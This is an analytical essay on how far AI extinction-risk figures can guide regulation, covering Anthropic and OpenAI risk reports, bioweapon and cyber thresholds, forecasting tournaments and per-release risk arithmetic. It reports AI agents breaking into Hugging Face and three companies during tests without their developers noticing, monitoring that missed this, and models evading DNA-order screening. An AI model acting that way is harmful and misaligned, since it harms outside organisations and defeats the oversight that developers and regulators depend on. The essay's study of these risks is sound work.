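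One problem is that the tests have become too easy. Anthropic used to give each model a set of AI research tasks, and if the model failed them, the company could be confident that it was far from automating research. Opus 5 beats the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of these tasks, so the results no longer justify that confidence. The company now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of how much AI speeds them up, most of which it keeps private. Axios reports that Anthropic wrote of Model 2, "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports".

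This sort of evidence had already drawn criticism. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because of a survey of how its employees used the model. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report's section on automated research. It found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. A regulator deciding before release could have commissioned the tests, but couldn't have waited to see whether such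 reports appeared.

METR later tested Mythos 5 and agreed with Anthropic that the model was well below the level of human engineers, according to the June card. Such outside checks still depend largely on the company. A trust that helps govern Anthropic had the power to request an external review of the August report but hadn't used it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5, but according to Gaydio, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute before release.

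### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic assesses weapons separately, with two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which covers new weapons, if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

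Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says nobody can be fully confident either way. On virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.59, while experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long tasks about designing and acquiring a virus, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It did less well at designing DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, and Anthropic's lowest level of concern starts at ten.

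The company released the model anyway because it had safeguards in place, including classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. With these safeguards, it considers the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible", a worse rating than it gave misalignment in the same card. That rating doesn't apply when a filter isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites a disclosure in the August Risk Report that the filters didn't cover the company's chats with contractors for eleven months up to April 2026. Contractors are presumably easier to trace than members of the public, but they were using the company's models without a safeguard on which its ratings depended.

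Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2, but the evidence was more mixed. On a task to design RNA sequences and predict their properties, the model did better on average than three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had also attempted it. But Anthropic also twice had an early version of Opus 5 plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design project by itself. One attempt produced 17 of the 30 designs after the model abandoned part of the goal. The other produced nothing, and the model stopped responding for the last eight hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs on the same project.

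In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi finds the failed projects unpersuasive because no smart user would let a model sit idle for eight hours in an expensive experiment. He is right that the test should be what a capable team could achieve with the model, particularly since CB-2 is defined in terms of a well-funded team. Anthropic could have studied this directly by having people work with Opus 5, but it ran no such trials because it didn't consider the model more capable than Mythos 5.

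### OpenAI's Critical level

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Critical level describes this capability but doesn't include a probability that anyone will use Astra this way, or that Astra will do so on its own.

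OpenAI had less than a month's warning. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it couldn't rule out this level. The safeguards it added include stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring of the tools the model uses, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI planned to limit advanced security work to a group of testers at first, and to widen access later for people who defend computer systems. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the version on general release helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws but won't write attacks.

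OpenAI's "Critical" describes Astra's abilities before any safeguards, while Anthropic's "very low" is its estimate of the misalignment risk that remains after its precautions. The two labels therefore don't show that OpenAI released a far more dangerous model than Anthropic did. Astra may well be better at hacking than Opus 5. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, while Opus 5 reached about 70% of the possible steps, though the two companies may have run the test differently. A law that set the same limit for both would have to choose either abilities before safeguards or misalignment risk after precautions, and make both companies report it.

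### How both of Hubinger's estimates can be true

Hubinger's two estimates are consistent because "low" describes the risk from existing models, while the 10% concerns their self-improving successors. He wrote that this self-improvement is "happening faster than we thought".

Current models can add to later risk by helping to build more dangerous models, and Anthropic's ratings count only part of that help. The company considers whether a model might sabotage its successors, but it counts the help a model gives as instructed only once the model crosses a separate threshold. Either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI must dramatically accelerate progress, which the company checks by looking for a sustained doubling of its pace. Opus 5 provides "a meaningful acceleration" but less than a doubling, so Anthropic treats this type of risk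 as not applicable to it. METR's review of the February report raised a related objection, that AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the danger, well before it automates research completely.

For anyone who shares Hubinger's fear, this is the most serious omission, because a model could be correctly rated "very low" risk and still bring superintelligence a year closer.

System cards also can't cover everything that happens to a model later. Anthropic ran most of its tests on the final version of Opus 5 with its safeguards on, but it removes some of the blocks for security professionals it has approved. OpenAI (2026) released Astra on 3 September and on 29 September added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A regulator who had approved Astra at release based on the original card would have had to review it again within a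 month.

A card for one company's model also doesn't cover what people can do by combining that model with another company's. Opus 5, for example, will look for security flaws in source code but blocks many of the steps that would turn a flaw into an attack. Someone could find a flaw with Opus 5 and then use a rival's model with weaker safeguards to turn it into an attack, even though each model might look acceptable in its own developer's tests.

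### Incidents before release

Several serious incidents in 2026 happened while developers were testing or training models, with no customer involved. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents, about 700 according to the Los Angeles Times, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic's models hacked three companies without Anthropic's knowledge, and in a letter of 10 August the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked Amodei to explain how. In a follow-up letter, the office asked which models and types of evaluation were included in the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed, and how close one model had come to obtaining money.

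In his post on the Risk Report, thezvi uses these cases to challenge Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving model. The company hadn't noticed the three break-ins until the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Breaking into a real company ought to be easier to notice than a subtle flaw in safety research, though this failure doesn't prove that Anthropic's monitoring would miss deliberate sabotage.

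A rule that applied only at release would not have covered these incidents, because the models did the damage during tests. Requiring developers to test every model's hacking skills thoroughly before release could make such accidents more common by giving models more opportunities to hack real systems, unless the law also set standards for isolating them during the tests.

Such a rule would also miss any model that a developer keeps for itself. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Its staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If the danger comes from AI that builds better AI, as Hubinger believes, a regulator has more reason to examine Model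 2 than most of the models Anthropic sells.

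## How much weight can the numbers bear as probabilities?

Anthropic can at least test Model 2 before it rates the model's risk. Hubinger had nothing comparable to test when he gave his figure of over 10%, because the superintelligence he fears doesn't exist yet. Hinton told *Newsnight*, of his own 10%, that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times.

People usually support a probability in one of three ways. They count how often something has happened, like the insurer with the flooded houses. They calculate the probability from a model that has passed tests. Or they point to a forecaster's record, as when a patient trusts the hunch of a doctor whose earlier hunches were mostly right. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI extinction figures have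 none of these supports and that governments shouldn't base policy on them.

### Counts, models and records

Their argument starts from the premise that a government owes people a reason when it restricts their freedom, for example by stopping companies from publishing models that anyone can download. An investor, by contrast, can back a hunch without explaining it to anyone. A forecaster's estimate of 10% is a poor reason for a restriction unless the forecaster can explain the number.

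Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the one in question. Car insurers can choose between several classes, and their estimates might differ by a tolerable 20% as a result. For AI extinction, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They are right, and the estimate also depends largely on the class chosen. It would be much higher if we counted species, most of which have died out, than if we counted technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity.

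A model can be used to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened if the system is simple enough. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The unknowns with AI are future inventions and how governments respond to them, and nobody has a tested model for predicting either.

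People have built models anyway. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk up to 2070 into steps and estimated each one, given the steps before it. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the first four:

- AI systems that can plan and act strategically become possible and affordable: 65%
- people have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%
- it is much harder to build ones that don't seek power than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%
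- some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as over $1 trillion: 65%

Multiplying these four estimates gives about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe was 5%. Each of the four is still a judgment, and raising them all by 15 percentage points would increase the product to 33%, while lowering them all by 15 points would reduce it to 4%.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, accounts for this uncertainty in the inputs, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Even if the risk is probably below 3%, though, the overall probability of catastrophe can be higher. Someone who gives a 60% chance that the true risk is 0.5%, and a 40% chance that it is 20%, can truthfully say that the risk is probably 0.5%. But her own probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4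 × 20%, or 8.3%, which is the number she should use in a decision.

That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to something as different as an AI catastrophe. They also argue that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better.

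That number is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 110,000 are enough. If all the questions concern events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has 1,100 settled forecasts about rare disasters, so in practice they are right to call it "simply empirically undetectable".

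They also suspect that the figures are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then they work among others who believe it. This is plausible, but the essay leaves out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for deciding on a law, but it is a bad one for estimating a quantity, because correcting only for overestimation will make the estimate too low.

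### The persuasion tournament

The participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament should have been the people most able to produce a well-supported number. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. Participants first made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams and wrote down their arguments.

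Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the organisers paid participants partly for persuasive arguments and partly for how well they predicted the other participants' forecasts. The second method, called reciprocal scoring, has worked in some settings where researchers could check the results. It rewards accuracy only if thinking hard leads people toward the same answer.

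In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives median forecasts, taken from Hadshar, for about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters.

| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

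The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight for extinction by 2100 and by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. People within each group disagreed too. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

After months of argument, "few minds were changed", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

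Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, gave a more mundane explanation, which was that the debate was spread over 59 questions and none of the experts he met seemed to know much about machine learning. Scott Alexander, who quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, points out that the two groups gave similar answers where they had past data, for example on global warming or how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the same people with the same incentives stopped agreeing when they had no past data to use.

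The institute then held a smaller debate about AI alone. In the spring of 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics took part for eight weeks, with the typical sceptic spending 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes were small and partly due to events outside the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

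Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the disagreement. They also didn't expect the next few years to settle it. The participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change both groups' minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the others started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. Both assumptions are plausible, and nobody knows how to test which one applies to AI.

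Part of the gap was a disagreement about timing. When asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. The typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450.

### What has happened since

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-range questions were known, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four measures of progress, and experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance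 and experts 8.6%.

The experts' record doesn't show that they are probably right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and how high they put the long-range risks. So far, the record has not helped in judging the extinction forecasts, which Narayanan and Kapoor said it couldn't do.

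These results also show that averaging forecasts has limits. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's because individual errors partly cancelled out, so Shendruk goes too far in dismissing averages of p(doom) as many baseless numbers turned into one baseless number. But errors cancel out only if they point in different directions, and on AI progress both groups erred in the same direction.

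Faster progress gives both groups a reason to raise their estimates. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who were told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070 raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Agreement about when such AI will arrive would therefore reduce the ratio between the two medians from about nine to six.

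In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is the closest recent question to one about extinction. The institute reported that the median expert gave 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% without assuming either scenario. They were different people, so the comparison can't show whether experts have become less worried, but neither 2026 figure is higher than the 2022 one, despite four years of major progress in AI.

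Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence. This is weaker evidence against the warnings because the panel has sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. METR had measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

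### Can anyone prove the figures wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has a different objection. In a CNN story that Scripps News carried in September 2026, she said scientific claims must be falsifiable ("You need to be able to prove or disprove them"), or they become like religious arguments.

Humanity's survival would falsify a prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2036, but not Hubinger's claim that there is a 10% chance of it, because that claim also implies that survival is likely. A weather forecaster's 10% forecasts can be checked over a hundred such days, when it should rain on about ten, but the claim about 2036 can be checked only once. If you trusted a person who said 10% and a person who said 1% equally, and humanity survived, your trust should move from 50–50 to about 48–52 in favor of the person who said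 1%.

Khlaaf is right that nobody can test the figure directly, but low figures, such as a sceptic's one in a million, are just as hard to test. Khlaaf's objection is a reason to distrust everyone's numbers, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

It has more force against the story behind some of the high numbers. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN that he fears AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or with something more advanced. He isn't worried about AI seizing existing ones. Such AI would find methods that people can't imagine, so the obstacles critics raise, such as nuclear controls kept off the internet or the difficulty of making a virus, hardly weaken his argument. His reasoning isn't absurd, since a club chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves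 will beat him. But the player knows this because grandmasters have beaten players like him thousands of times, and superintelligence has no such record.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts this kind of argument in conversation but says that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Developers' tests can supply some of that evidence. If tests kept showing that models could not help design a virus or get around their monitoring, even as the models became more capable in other ways, the worried forecasters would have a reason to lower their numbers. Such results would tie the 10% to something people can observe, though they would not test the figure itself.

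### Acting on a rough number

Defenders of the figures reply that people often have to make decisions without frequencies. A government can't count how often its neighbour has invaded under present circumstances, but it must still decide how much to spend on defence. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that unique events can have probabilities. But when a minister asks for more tanks, parliament can examine the neighbour's troop movements and threats, and a general's estimate of 15% would not persuade it without such evidence. The comparison supports acting on a judgment when the reasons for it are open to inspection, and an executive who gives an interviewer only a percentage hasn't provided those reasons.

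Another reply is that people who refuse to name a probability still act as if they had one. Take a homeowner who declines to pay £200 for a year's insurance against a £100,000 flood. If money is all that matters to him, he is acting as if the chance of a flood were below 0.2%. A legislature that does nothing about AI is making a similar bet. This reply is correct, and it is a good answer to anyone who treats inaction as neutral. But we can learn from the homeowner's choice only whether his number is above or below 0.2%. He rarely needs to know whether the chance is 10% or 25% to make a decision.

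According to a summary, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable. That works for predictions about AI progress, as the tournament's 38 questions showed. For extinction, other people can hold forecasters accountable only by asking for their reasons.

The most important reply is that a wide range of estimates can still matter if even the low end is too high to ignore. Some sceptics in the 2023 debate thought so. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who considered 1% "a high risk", and another who wanted the same policy response whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a much lower probability than the experts did, but still about five times the probability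 they gave extinction from nuclear war. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such dangers.

The range does reach negligible levels, though. A quarter of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 close to zero, and their median for 2030 was one in a million. People also find small probabilities hard to express. According to a reader's comment under the institute's announcement, a public survey connected with the tournament found that people who answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, gave risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the answer format probably affected practised forecasters less, but nobody in the exchange knew how much less.

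Counting every probability as too high, however small, would also make the estimate irrelevant. If extinction is bad enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They prefer policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a sensible policy should also work well if the risk is high.

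A weaker version of the reply about a wide range holds. A person who says 10% and admits to guessing still doesn't think the chance is one in a million. When researchers who build AI, and many superforecasters with no stake in it, decline to call the risk negligible after months of argument, a legislator has good reason to investigate and to ask what precautions would cost. But their estimates are not measurements she can put into a formula. If someone shows her a calculation that starts from 10%, she should ask whether the recommendation changes at 0.38%.

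## What does an industry-wide figure imply about one release?

Suppose the legislator accepts Hubinger's figure after all and puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10%. A regulator deciding about one new model needs its per-release risk, the chance that this particular model leads to extinction. To work that out from the 10%, the regulator would have to know how many models contribute to the risk and how unequally they contribute. The calculation below uses invented values for both, so it illustrates the problem and doesn't estimate the risk of any real model.

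### Sharing 10% among 300 releases

Assume that developers worldwide release 300 frontier models in the decade, and that if a catastrophe happens, one of those 300 causes it. If every release carries the same risk p, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p)^300, which must equal 90%. So

p = 1 − 0.9^(1/300) ≈ 0.035%,

or about 1 in 2,850. The releases don't have to be independent, provided that p means the chance that a model causes the catastrophe when none of its predecessors has.

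Equal shares are unlikely, since Hubinger expects the danger to come from future systems. Calculating unequal shares requires a conversion, because probabilities don't simply add up (two 60% risks don't make 120%). Chances of survival multiply, so their logarithms add. On the scale −ln(1 − p), the 300 releases total −ln(0.9), or 0.1054. If the ten most capable releases account for nine-tenths of that total, each gets 0.00948, which converts back to a probability of 0.94%, or about 1 in 106. The other 290 share the remaining tenth, which gives each a probability of about 1 in 27,500.

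| Share of the ten most capable releases | Risk of each of the ten | Risk of each of the other 290 |
|---|---|---|
| The same as everyone else's | 1 in 2,850 | 1 in 2,850 |
| Nine-tenths of the total | 1 in 106 | 1 in 27,500 |
| All of it | 1 in 95 | 0 |

The industry-wide risk is 10% in every row, but in the middle row some releases are about 260 times as dangerous as others. A regulator who knows only the 10% figure can't tell whether the release awaiting approval is one of the more dangerous ones.

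Ranking the models by capability is of limited help. If AI keeps improving, nearly all of the decade's ten most capable releases will come near its end. Most flagship models will therefore finish the decade among the other 290, even though each is among the most capable in the world when it comes out.

The number of releases matters less than how the risk is distributed among them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will be released each year with at least a tenth of the training computation of the largest model so far. Its median forecast is 14 to 16 a year up to 2028, with a likely range of 6 to 35. If the median pace lasted a decade, there would be about 150 releases, with an average risk of 1 in 1,420 per release. The likely range would give 60 to 350 releases, with an average risk of 1 in 570 to 1 in 3,320. The assumed 300 is therefore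 towards the high end, unless the regulator also counts updates and modified versions as releases.

The assumption that a released model causes the catastrophe is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily without intending to release it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a powerful enough model could escape control or manipulate its supervisors before its training finishes. If models that developers never release account for half the total risk, the risk of every release in the table halves. Someone who fears AI that builds better AI inside a company may need to attribute more than half to unreleased models.

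### A small chance of losing everyone

A 1 in 27,500 risk of extinction is roughly a third of an American's chance of dying on the road this year, but a road accident kills a few people and extinction would kill everyone. With 8.3 billion people alive, that risk amounts to about 300,000 expected deaths, meaning the average toll if humanity could run the same risk many times. For one of the ten most dangerous releases, the same calculation gives 78 million expected deaths.

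This is a powerful reply to anyone who thinks that dividing the 10% makes it harmless. An advocate can ask which other product a company may sell with an expected toll of 300,000. (Cigarettes are one, but nobody offers them as a model of good regulation.)

The estimate of 300,000 expected deaths is proportional to the credence it starts from, which is a judgment. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction by 2050 a median chance of 0.03%. Even if all of that risk fell within one decade, each lesser release would carry about 860 expected deaths, roughly the number of people on two full jumbo jets. Few regulators would allow that, so the argument still holds at a credence some 350 times lower than Hubinger's. But the superforecasters' median for 2030 was one in a million, and using that for the decade would leave about three expected deaths.

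The argument also requires the outcome to be extinction. If part of the 10% covers futures in which people survive but lose control, multiplying the full 10% by 8.3 billion overstates the expected deaths. Amodei's 25% can't be used for the same reason. But the calculation also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, which some philosophers would consider most of the loss.

Finally, the 290 lesser releases may not share their tenth of the risk equally. If 20 of them carried all of it, each would have a risk of about 1 in 1,900, or 4.4 million expected deaths, and the other 270 would have none. The 290 together would still have about 87 million expected deaths. The argument therefore supports checking every release more than it supports any belief about a particular one.

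An opponent could add that the calculation leaves out the lives a model might save, perhaps 300,000 if it speeds up medical research. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators weigh benefits against deaths. The regulators took aviation as a model of good safety and calculated how much benefit, measured by company revenue, it provides for each death it risks. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since a scientific breakthrough may be worth far more to the public than to the company selling the model. Nobody has a good estimate of the lives saved either, so the opponent's number would be at least as speculative as the advocate's.

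### Limits on other dangers

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on the risk of serious accidents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed one for extinction. In pretrial testimony in December 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said people would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. His benchmark was the background risk from asteroids.

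| Danger | Limit | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure that stops an airliner from flying on and landing safely (US) | 1 in a billion | flight hour | Koessler and colleagues |
| Damage to a reactor's core (US) | 1 in 10,000 | reactor-year | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant (UK) | unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | plant-year | Koessler and colleagues |
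| 1,000 deaths from the transport of dangerous substances (UK) | unacceptable at 1 in 10,000, acceptable at 1 in a million | year | Koessler and colleagues |
| 1,000 deaths at a fixed installation or in a tunnel (Switzerland) | unacceptable at 1 in a billion, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | year | Koessler and colleagues |
| Human extinction from AI (Russell's proposal) | 1 in 100 million | year | PC Gamer |

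Copying another industry's limit doesn't settle the right one for AI, since the Swiss limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people are 100,000 times as strict as the British ones. Some regulators also require the chance of an accident to fall much faster than the number of deaths rises. Under a Dutch rule for nuclear plants, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as unlikely. If you extend that rule to 8.3 billion deaths, far beyond its purpose, it allows a yearly chance of about 1.5 in 10^23, which is so low that no one could show that any technology meets it.

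Russell's reasoning for his number is less rigorous than it looks. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year and concludes that extinction should be 10 to 100 times less likely. His starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage, which makes his limit on extinction risk stricter. But a factor of 10 to 100 is small for the difference between a meltdown and the death of everyone, which makes the limit looser.

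### Per hour, per year or per century

Hubinger's 10% covers ten years and aviation's limit of one in a billion covers one hour, so it means nothing that the first number is a hundred million times the second. Converting the units isn't enough to make such figures comparable, either. Spread over the roughly 876,600 hours in a century, Ord's 10% comes to about 1.2 in ten million per hour, close to aviation's target of one in ten million per flight hour for all dangerous system failures in an aircraft combined. Someone could therefore use a 10% estimate to call AI either a hundred million times too dangerous or about as safe as an airliner's systems.

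The second comparison is wrong because the events differ so much in severity. At the aviation target's failure rate, an aircraft carrying 200 people would have one expected death per 50,000 flight hours. Ord's figure, if it referred only to extinction, would mean about 1,000 expected deaths every hour. The hours also differ, because a flight hour measures the use of one aircraft, while Ord's figure covers all the AI in the world for each hour of calendar time, however many copies are running.

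A limit also depends on how many ways of failing it covers. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, European guidance on certifying aircraft, derives its limit of one in a billion from the overall accident rate. Serious accidents from system failures had been happening about once in ten million flight hours, and new designs were not to do worse. No one can check a design against that target until they have analysed all its systems together, so the guidance assumes, "arbitrarily", that about 100 potential failures could each bring down an aircraft, and allows each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion. Koessler and colleagues report that the American rocket industry instead moved from separate limits to a combined one, replacing a limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

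Aviation divides one in ten million by 100 to set a limit of one in a billion, and an engineer must then show by analysis that the part meets it. Dividing 10% among 300 releases is similar arithmetic, but the resulting 1 in 2,850 is an average derived from a guess, so it is not evidence about any particular developer's model.

Even in aviation, regulators don't require a probability for every failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on calculating these probabilities, exempts certain failures of escape slides and emergency lighting because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. For these failures, the agency accepts specific design features or reliability tests instead.

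Russell's comparison depends on a time period he does not state. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Given his limits of one in 100 million and one in a billion, both multiples imply a risk of about 0.1% a year, which is equivalent to 10% over a century. Over Hubinger's ten years, the same 10% would be 1.05% a year, and AI would exceed the limits by about ten times as much as Russell claimed.

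Such a credence can fairly be compared with an existing limit on an individual's yearly risk of death, because if everybody dies, each person's chance of dying equals the chance of extinction. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, similar to the risks of ordinary life. Hubinger's figure is about 105 times that bound, and 10% over a century is about ten times it. Many regulators now use a limit of one in a million, a hundred times stricter than Starr's.

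Anyone who believes either credence should therefore think that the average yearly risk from AI is too high by the standards of other industries. Dividing that risk among releases doesn't change this. If 30 releases a year shared Russell's limit of one in 100 million equally, each could carry a risk of about 1 in 3 billion. Even the lesser releases in the example exceed that by a factor of about 100,000, but only because the example assumes that together they carry a tenth of the danger.

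Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the best claim to set such levels for AI, but propose no number. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They recommend that developers choose a risk threshold, work out which abilities would raise a model's risk above it, and mainly test for those abilities.

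In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) propose thresholds that also mostly describe abilities. A model exceeds the threshold for weapons if it is substantially more useful than the internet and technical manuals to someone planning an attack. They would like to add probabilities later. They give the example of AI that speeds up its own development by "y%" and makes loss of control "z%" more likely, but don't give values for y or z.

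### From the average to one model

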